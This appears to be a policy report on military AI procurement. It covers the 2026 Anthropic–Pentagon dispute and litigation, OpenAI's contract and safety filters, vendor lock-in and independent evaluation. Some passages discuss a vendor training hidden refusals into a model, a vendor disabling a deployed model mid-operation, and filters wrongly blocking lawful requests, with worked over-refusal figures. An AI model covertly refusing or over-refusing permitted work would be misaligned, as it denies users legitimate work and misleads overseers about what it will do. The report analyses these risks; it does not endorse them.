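The memo treats governance requirements as obstacles to deployment and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The argument is fairly strong for a tool that summarises reports, since officers can catch many of its errors and lose time every day they go without it, but it is much weaker for software that picks targets.

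A model can also perform poorly at a lawful task. For example, the law does not stop a staff officer from asking a model that is bad at arithmetic how much fuel a convoy needs. An "any lawful use" clause leaves the buyer to discover such weaknesses itself.

### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

The dispute with Anthropic began before the memo, in autumn 2025, when the company and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

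From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled activities that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an agency may lawfully read a million public posts but could never have hired enough analysts to do so, whereas a model might read them overnight.

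Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it decided that Anthropic did not suit its needs.

Hegseth met him on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors and none would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

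On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

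Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo from Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting, and that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception for a prohibited use. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable during an operation.

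The memo's other complaints were about Anthropic's conduct. Michael objected to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and said its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. In fact, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to another contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

### What the courts have decided

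The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the first law. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to other vendors.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no prior notice or chance to respond. The relevant law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read that definition as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, but not an open refusal to accept a contract term.

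Anthropic showed, without rebuttal from the government, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Michael had said in a declaration on 17 March that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

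Lin doubted that the Pentagon believed its own warning. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the judges declined to suspend the designation, after weighing one company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the three judges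 suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation.

Two federal judges sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, ruling that the government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk, while Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not perform functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026).

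On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

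A third case is the government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. The court put the appeal on hold at the government's request, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

| Court | Subject | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of California | First designation, Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors | Judgment for Anthropic on 27 August; Lin refused to delay its effect |
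| Ninth Circuit | Government's appeal against the March injunction | On hold from April, to await the D.C. Circuit; still open in October |
| D.C. Circuit | Second designation, under the 2018 law | Ruling for the Pentagon on 25 September; rehearing request pending in mid-November |

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but the California judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties. The two courts disagree about the Constitution as well as the wording of two statutes. The D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation.

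Katsas's concern is broader than deliberate sabotage. Suppose Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to select targets for autonomous weapons. Anthropic would consider the refusal a safety feature, but a commander relying on the model would consider it a failure. If Anthropic disclosed the change, the Pentagon could test for it and reject the new version. Otherwise, testers might miss it, because they cannot try every situation.

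Requiring vendors to disclose trained refusals and letting the Pentagon keep using the old version would deal with much of this risk. Lin found no evidence in the record that the Pentagon had considered any less intrusive measure. Any vendor's model could contain hidden refusals, so the case for excluding only Anthropic depends on whether it is more likely than other vendors to add them. Its principles give it a possible motive, but it stated its two limits openly for months and offered to leave, which is evidence against a plan to impose them secretly.

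### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its agreement covering classified networks a few hours after Hegseth announced the designation. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "rushed". The agreement permits "any lawful use" and refers to existing rules on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in law enforcement.

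OpenAI says the agreement refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today". If so, a later Pentagon decision to relax its policy on autonomous weapons would not apply to OpenAI's models. But the clause adds little to what the rules already prohibited in February 2026, and Tillipman notes that it also lets the Pentagon interpret those rules first.

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March Altman announced an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

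The word "intentionally" could matter a lot. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a foreign arms dealer from 50,000 intercepted messages, and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans. The analyst was looking for the dealer's network, so the Pentagon could argue that nobody intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance. That argument would be much harder to make if the analyst then asked for everything in the messages about those 300 people. Even without that second request, another office could use the profiles.

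Tillipman suggests two ways to close the gap. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include information about Americans that a search will foreseeably turn up. Or it could treat finding such information as a regulated event, so that the system would, for instance, hide the 300 names and record who asked to see them.

OpenAI relies more on technology than on this wording. It says its models run only in the cloud and that it controls their safeguards (the "safety stack"). It also says it can run and update classifiers that detect forbidden requests, and that its staff with security clearances stay involved. Cloud-only deployment makes it hard to put a model on board a drone that must attack after losing its data link, but a commander could still use the model to choose targets beforehand.

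Anthropic therefore had firm contract terms but no technical means of enforcing them, while OpenAI accepted looser terms and kept control of the software. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling a tool during an operation. The structure may remove OpenAI's contractual grounds for disabling a tool. But because OpenAI hosts the model and updates the filters, it has more technical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, unless the unpublished terms prevent this.

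### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

The published terms don't settle whether OpenAI's safeguards or the "any lawful use" clause prevails when the safeguards block something the law permits. The January memo favours the clause. Altman has told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He also said he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He said he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

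In practice, when an officer first sends a request, the filter allows or blocks it. Over the following days, the Pentagon can press OpenAI to change the filter, and over months it can move its work elsewhere.

Filters also block proper requests, and these mistakes can easily outnumber the correct blocks. Suppose, hypothetically, that staff send 100,000 requests a month, of which 100 are improper. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the improper requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the proper ones would stop 95 improper requests and 999 proper ones, so about 91 per cent of its blocks would be mistakes. The Pentagon would have good reason to complain about this filter, even though it catches most improper requests.

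A contract could let a designated senior officer override a block at once, provided that the system logged the request and a lawyer outside the officer's unit reviewed it within three days. The military would not have to telephone the vendor during an operation, but it would have to justify the override afterwards. Without overrides, officers in this example would lose 999 legitimate answers a month. The power would be limited to designated senior officers because the filter would stop very little if every user could override it. The filter blocks about 36 requests a day, so a small team could check every override even if officers overrode all the blocks.

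The buyer and the vendor have to settle a disagreement of principle before they sign the contract, because an override would not settle it. One example is Anthropic's refusal to allow a use that it thinks the law should forbid.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company over its usage policy. If each vendor wrote its own policy, a headquarters that used four models would have to follow four sets of rules. Soldiers would also be at risk if they planned an operation around a tool and its vendor then withdrew it. Lin's findings undercut that last point in the case of Claude Gov, but it remains serious for any model that a vendor hosts.

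The companies reply that they know where their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This argument supports the limit on autonomous warfare better than the one on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a troop carrier from a bus is a technical question that the Pentagon can test for itself, and the limit should end if a later model passes. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, but it was mainly a judgement about privacy and the state of the law, in which a company has no special expertise. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company may decline work for that reason, but its values are not evidence about the model.

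Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide. A statute would apply no matter which model the government used, unlike a limit in one vendor's contract. She is also troubled that a chief executive announced new limits on military surveillance in a social media post, after a public outcry and without formal legal review.

Her argument is strongest on surveillance, which affects people who are not party to the contract and cannot find out what it permits. But legislation takes time, and Anthropic complained that the law had already fallen behind the technology. Until Congress acts, a vendor's refusal may be the only limit on some lawful uses of its model.

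### Changing a vendor's product

The Pentagon gained a lot from Anthropic by negotiating. The company made a version of Claude for national security work, loosened its usage policy and agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It did not drop the last two in response to Hegseth's ultimatum.

Accepting that ultimatum would have changed Anthropic's contract more than its product, because the two prohibitions had no technical enforcement. The designation lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and get models elsewhere, but it does not oblige Anthropic to change the product. Hegseth's other threat was to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. But even if the government can compel a company to hand over an existing model, making unwilling engineers train a better one would be much harder.

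The Pentagon may have had more influence over other companies. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" on the day that Hegseth punished Anthropic for refusing it, though it might have agreed anyway. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment. However, in the only documented change to its terms in the following days, OpenAI added a restriction because employees and customers protested.

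Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated that the government's combined measures against it would cost billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Much of that projected loss came from Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government later conceded he had no statutory authority to issue. The D.C. Circuit's ruling still lets the Pentagon keep a vendor's model out of its contractors' defence work, so a company that refuses the clause now risks losing that business as well as its own contract.

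## Competition, dependence and the cost of changing supplier

When a vendor resists, a defence buyer's other ways of controlling it mostly depend on the threat to buy from someone else. The Army can fail a model in a test, but it will probably field the model anyway if its headquarters cannot work without it. The Army can also withhold a milestone payment or refuse an update, but a vendor that knows the Army has no alternative can wait. Vendor lock-in means that changing supplier would cost so much or take so long that the buyer cannot credibly threaten to do it.

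### When a threat to leave is credible

A buyer gains by leaving only if the harm of accepting the vendor's terms exceeds the cost of switching plus the value of the capability it loses in the meantime:

*H* > *S* + *mL*

Here *H* is the harm, *S* the one-off cost of switching, *m* the number of months the switch takes, and *L* the capability lost each month.

Suppose the Army rents a planning tool under a contract with three years left (all figures here are invented). The vendor raises its price and stops supplying logs, which the Army estimates will do $30 million of harm over the three years. For each month that staff have no working tool, the Army loses capability worth $4 million.

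| | No tested substitute | Tested substitute |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost of switching | $25 million | $8 million |
| Time to switch | 15 months | 2 months |
| Capability lost meanwhile | $60 million | $8 million |
| Total cost of leaving | **$85 million** | **$16 million** |
| Harm of accepting the terms | $30 million | $30 million |
| Is the threat credible? | No | Yes |

If the Army had no substitute, the vendor could impose terms costing it almost $85 million before leaving became the better choice. A tested substitute lowers that limit to $16 million, even if the Army never uses it. Keeping the substitute ready might cost $3 million a year in licences and tests, or $9 million in all, but it would save the Army at least $14 million in this dispute.

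The substitute has to be nearly as good as the original. If it were permanently worse by $500,000 a month, the 34 months after the switch would add $17 million to the cost of leaving. That would raise the total to $33 million, and the threat to leave would no longer be credible.

A right to keep using the old tool until a new one is ready also helps. With this right but no substitute, the Army would pay $25 million to switch and suffer $12.5 million of harm during 15 more months on the vendor's terms. The total, $37.5 million, is far below $85 million but still too high to make the Army's threat to switch credible.

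### What the vendor would lose

A credible threat to change supplier has little effect on a vendor that gets only a small share of its revenue from the contract. Anthropic had run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) of about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is roughly $222 million a day, more than the $200 million maximum total value of the company's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon.

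The contract was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue during the dispute in February, because the company has grown very quickly since then. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gives revenue for the third quarter, and the growth rate implies about $11.6 billion for the second, which is still 58 times the contract's maximum value.

The Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic therefore came mainly from outside the contract. In March, a lawyer for the company told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, Axios reported in *AI policy's new power center*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also lists the Pentagon among the risks in the filing for its share sale. Anthropic evidently kept growing despite the lost business, although it might have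 grown faster otherwise.

A firm that depends on defence orders has more reason to comply with the government's requests. A hypothetical start-up that earns $50 million of its $60 million revenue from the Army could go bankrupt if the Army left, so it would probably hand over its logs and retrain its model when asked. Some real companies of this kind gained from Anthropic's removal. Stone (2026) described generals and investors calling small defence AI start-ups in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

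Start-ups that live on defence orders can rarely afford to train a frontier model. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. These start-ups would usually have to build on someone else's model, perhaps one with open weights. The Pentagon may therefore have the most influence over companies that do not make the most capable models.

Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting and command software, falls between these cases. Its quarterly revenue rose 96 per cent to about $2.3 billion (Gerut, 2026). Even Palantir is becoming less dependent on government work, as its US commercial revenue has exceeded its government revenue for the first time (Dina, 2026). Still, the Pentagon has asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven in fiscal year 2027. If Palantir received all of it, that would be about 16 per cent of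 its annual revenue at the current pace. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would hurt Palantir far more than it hurt Anthropic.

### Replacing Claude

Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon had no tested substitute there when its dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official conceding that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

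Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure networks, as saying that swapping models was simple. Reconnecting everything engineers have built around the old model, getting security approval and retraining users takes longer. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office takes the department months. She also worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

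According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), the removal meant Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software, because Maven used prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the first weeks, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

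Others delayed the change because they liked Claude or expected a settlement. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would agree before the deadline. Such reluctance weakens a buyer's threat to switch suppliers, because a vendor that hears about it has reason to keep refusing the buyer's terms.

The removal went faster than Saunders's estimate might suggest. On 10 September the Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent). Saunders's estimate was for replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon mostly kept its systems and changed the model inside them.

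It is less clear how much capability the military lost. Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. A contractor had told Reuters in March that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These opinions are weak evidence of which model makes fewer serious errors. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but both reports they cite for its difficulty in removing Claude date from March.

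The Pentagon chose to drop Claude at a difficult time, since the war on Iran began the day after it announced the designation. It limited the disruption by continuing to use Claude during a six-month phase-out. It may also have valued the effect on other vendors. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior official expected removing Claude to be an "enormous pain" but wanted to "make sure they pay a price". The switching condition covers only one dispute, and a buyer may accept a loss there to make its threats credible to the next vendor.

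### The May 2026 agreements

At a conference in May 2026, Michael said that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* reported that the department had recently signed deals with eight leading AI developers, which Michael said allowed "all lawful use cases". He later said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any vendor can fall behind its rivals.

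An agreement gives the Pentagon a possible substitute that is still untested. Michael explained that integrating a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. Even on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, Grok and ChatGPT did not join Gemini until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

Secure computing is another constraint. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tuning four models instead of one on classified intelligence reports would take roughly four times as much secure computing, which is scarce. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres.

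Substitutes also help less when one vendor can do something the others cannot. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Defense One reported that the government had drafted policies to let agencies use the model, even while it was fighting Anthropic in court.

### Maven and Palantir

The Pentagon replaced the model inside Maven but kept Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a project to label drone images. Google left after employees protested, and Palantir took over its contract. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). According to a news report on LexisNexis, that year's award was worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025.

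By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven, and Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a programme of record, which gives it stable funding (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026)). Mazol said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

Maven's popularity is a good reason to buy more of it, and a common platform makes it easier for commands to share data, but each new user makes it more expensive to change supplier. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers helped pay for its development. According to HigherGov, the Army ordered Maven software worth up to $3.2 million without competition in January 2026, on the grounds that only one company could supply it.

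On 4 August Feinberg signed a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir", instructing officials to fund up to $243.9 million of the company's services until 31 March 2027 and to look for ways to pay for more until the end of 2028. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) quotes the memo's explanation that Palantir was helping the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions. The money therefore appears to be for work beyond Maven, though the memo did not name the products.

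In *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, Wakeman (2026) noted that the memo left out the justification that the rules require for buying without competition. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department routinely issues similar memos for other companies, but declined to name any. Officials could still write the justification when they place the orders. By then, however, the company will know that the officials' superior has told them to fund it, so they will find it hard to insist on a lower price or better access to logs.

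Palantir sometimes argues for more competition. In May it protested against the Defense Intelligence Agency's refusal to consider a commercial product for a data analysis system, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) found that the company also won 40 per cent of the unclassified money spent in fiscal year 2025 under a simplified buying procedure meant partly to attract new suppliers. The total was only about $68 million, and most of Palantir's share came from a single award, but the result shows that such a procedure can still favour an established supplier.

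### Whether several vendors give the buyer more control

Competition helps a buyer that can tell which product is better. If four vendors each release a new version every three months, the Pentagon has 16 versions to test each year, compared with four from a single vendor. It has also cut its central test office. If it cannot keep up with the testing, it will probably choose by price, speed and what users like. Vendors would then have more reason to make a model fast and pleasant than to reduce rare errors that nobody measures.

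Competition may also reward the vendor that sets the fewest conditions on how its models are used. Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns about how the military might use their models, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Suppose three vendors all want a person to approve every strike. If all three insist, the Pentagon may have to agree. But any vendor that gives way can take the others' business, so each has a reason to do so first.

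The eight agreements fit this pattern but do not prove it, since some of the companies may never have wanted conditions. Vendors also have to consider their employees, who might protest as Google's did in 2018. The Pentagon could also use the same competition to get stronger safeguards. If it gave the most work to the vendor whose model best refused unlawful requests while answering lawful ones, the other vendors would have a reason to improve theirs. Having several vendors makes it easier for the Pentagon to get what it asks for, which so far has mostly been fewer restrictions.

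Holding several contracts can also hide the Pentagon's dependence on one vendor for each task. Rand Waldron, a vice president at the cloud company Oracle, told Nextgov/FCW (in remarks carried by Defense One) that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers. He said different models would probably suit coding, data analysis, supply chains and targeting. That makes sense if each model is best at its own job, but if only one is ready for targeting, the other three give the Pentagon no leverage over that model's vendor. For each important task, the Pentagon needs at least two models that it has tested and connected to its systems.

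A military can depend on a single integrator even when the integrator's product runs several AI models. The Pentagon could move Maven from Claude to other models within months partly because Palantir was there to rebuild the connections. In a dispute with Palantir itself, the Pentagon would have to replace the platform that holds its data and workflows and that 100,000 people are used to, and Palantir would have little reason to help quickly. Published interfaces and rights to the data would lower the cost of switching, but the Pentagon would not know by how much until it tried. To find out, it could have one command run a rival platform for a year on data exported from Maven. This would duplicate some work, but it would give the Pentagon a measured switching cost and the beginnings of a substitute.

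## Expertise, independent review and the role of legislatures

Comparing rival platforms or testing 16 model versions a year takes people who understand AI, and governments are short of them. Officials at five US agencies, including the Department of Defense (DOD), told GAO that limited access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers made it harder to buy AI.

### What GAO found in 13 purchases

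GAO published these interviews in its April 2026 study of AI acquisitions. Its auditors examined 13 purchases in depth at four agencies and analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the 13 purchases were military: Maven; Project Linchpin, which provides AI infrastructure and testing services for the Army; Cyclops, targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle; and NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot.

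GAO chose its cases for variety, not at random, so the study can show what went wrong in particular purchases but not how common those problems are elsewhere. It used a classified list of more than 200 AI-related DOD activities to help pick the four military cases. GAO looked less closely at the July 2025 agreements with frontier companies, which came after the last contract in the sample.

GAO grouped the problems into six areas and confirmed that all five agencies faced each of them. The military cases provide an example for every area, though in two of them the officials described a remedy.

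| Challenge | Military example |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | Maven built teams that combined computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers |
| Data and intellectual property rights | Maven's staff held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting officers, and still wanted more training |
| Traditional timescales and contracts | Linchpin officials said that five years of development followed by maintenance does not fit AI |
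| Requirements and contract terms | Maven's early contracts lacked requirements that would hold vendors accountable, so officials are adding performance measures to later ones |
| Early testing and continuous evaluation | Maven gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before it committed to larger purchases |
| Price and overall cost | The Army received proposals to license AI for the XM-30 at about $300,000 per vehicle per year |

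The XM-30 licences would have cost the Army more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles. Officials rejected the proposal and are looking for a cheaper arrangement. Linchpin's staff told GAO that government buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure it will need for years afterwards.

Civilian agencies provide more direct evidence of what happens without experts. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor to help assess benefits claims because they had too little technical knowledge. A military buyer with the same lack of knowledge would be unable to score bids on assurance.

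Officials who run some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample thought that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. If they are right, the buyer needs people who can judge the vendor's engineers throughout the contract, not just a panel of experts when it chooses a vendor.

None of the four agencies required its staff to record what they had learned. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that looked for signs of suicide risk in survey responses because the improvement it offered did not justify its cost. Officials did not document the lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA's staff noticed that their damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract.

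An April 2025 White House memorandum had told agencies to share such knowledge, including contract language, through an online repository built by the General Services Administration. GAO, which cannot order agencies to act, recommended that the four agencies require their staff to collect lessons systematically. All four agreed, and the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, planned to update its guidance by July 2026. For DOD, the recommendation covers contract clauses, so an Army office could in principle copy a retesting clause that had worked for Maven.

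### Waivers and a shrinking workforce

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memo set up a Barrier Removal Board to waive requirements that slow the adoption of AI. In *Governance as a "Blocker"*, Tillipman objects that the memo counts testing, contracting processes and authorisations to operate among the "blockers". In her view, this lets officials negotiate away oversight that should be a baseline for every purchase.

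Tillipman also worries that the Pentagon is losing the people who would have to use this discretion well. She describes an acquisition workforce depleted by retirements, buyouts and layoffs. The operational test office and the office for responsible AI, which are outside the contracting workforce, are also short of staff. She calls the gap between the power to waive rules and the capacity to oversee those waivers a "procurement integrity risk". Vendors have an incentive to press for waivers, and an overworked official may not have time to work out what a waived test would have revealed.

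The memo also made a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it but gave contracting officers no method for assessing that objectivity. The Pentagon's October templates still rely on vendors' documentation.

The department wants to remove barriers because it considers delay harmful. Its officials argue that AI must speed up the military's decisions against its opponents, as Vincent reported, and troops gain nothing from a model awaiting approval. The complaints GAO heard support part of this argument. Officials at Veterans Affairs said that contract approval alone could take up to a year. Some steps also repeat earlier work, as when the Navy examines software that the Air Force has already approved.

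A board could save months and lose very little by waiving a duplicate approval, but waiving the only test of how a targeting model performs in fog would be much riskier, and it takes expertise to tell them apart. The board could reduce the risk by recording a reason for each waiver, setting an expiry date and naming the evidence that will replace the missing test. An outside reviewer could then check whether the board received that evidence.

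### Britain's attempt to become an informed buyer

British MPs have also pressed for faster development of military AI. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) found a gap between the rhetoric of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) on AI and its practice, and said the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty. The committee wanted the MOD to accept more risk and develop AI in rapid iterations. To build skills, it recommended more AI in military education and easier movement of specialists between civilian and defence jobs.

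The committee found that complicated procurement and slow security clearance kept smaller suppliers away. Simona Soare of Lancaster University, a witness, estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of companies in the sector were small enterprises or start-ups, and said that fewer than one in five start-ups lasted four years. A ministry that buys from such firms will sometimes still be using a system after its vendor has closed, so it needs the model files and staff who can use them.

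The report is much less useful on whether the AI that Britain buys is safe. The MPs chose not to repeat the work on safety and accountability in a House of Lords committee's December 2023 study of autonomous weapons. They also had to look for expertise, so they appointed Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, as their adviser. At one of the three hearings behind the report, all the witnesses came from companies, including Anduril and Palantir. Legislators who depend on vendors to explain the technology have the same problem as the ministry they oversee.

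The MOD has since acted on some of these points. Its Commercial X team took the first recruits into a specialist skills programme for buyers in March 2025, and helped write a training package called "How to buy AI". The ministry also opened an office to help small businesses. A £900 million framework for AI that supports military decisions has 26 suppliers, half of them small or medium-sized British firms. CSIS welcomes the training but finds it cannot keep up with the pace and volume of future purchases. It proposes basic training for every procurement officer and a specialist level, with certificates that must be renewed, for those who manage riskier projects.

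CSIS also wants the MOD to develop a market of trusted suppliers and independent assurance firms. The ministry would publish the minimum evidence it expects at each of the five risk levels in JSP 936, its AI directive. Certification under a civilian scheme that another department is developing would count towards qualification for defence work, with extra checks for military conditions. The MOD would then buy testing, validation and monitoring from accredited firms under contracts separate from those for the AI itself, because an evaluator included in a vendor's bid would depend on that vendor for its fee.

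Civilian AI assurance in Britain has an £11 million innovation fund and a new £10.5 million measurement centre, together equal to about 2.4 per cent of the value of the MOD's framework for decision-support AI. The sums serve different purposes, but they suggest that the AI assurance market is starting from a much smaller base than the market for AI itself.

The MOD would still need its own experts if it bought assurance, because someone has to be able to recognise a poor evaluator. CSIS proposes giving that job to the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's AI specialists. The centre would also run the AI Model Arena, a pilot that tests models in realistic missions and under attack. CSIS wants to make the pilot permanent.

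### Outside evaluators, their fees and their access

An outside evaluator can bring skills that a ministry cannot hire at government salaries. If it works for several buyers, it may recognise a fault in one model that it has already seen in another. Its independence depends a lot on who pays for the evaluation.

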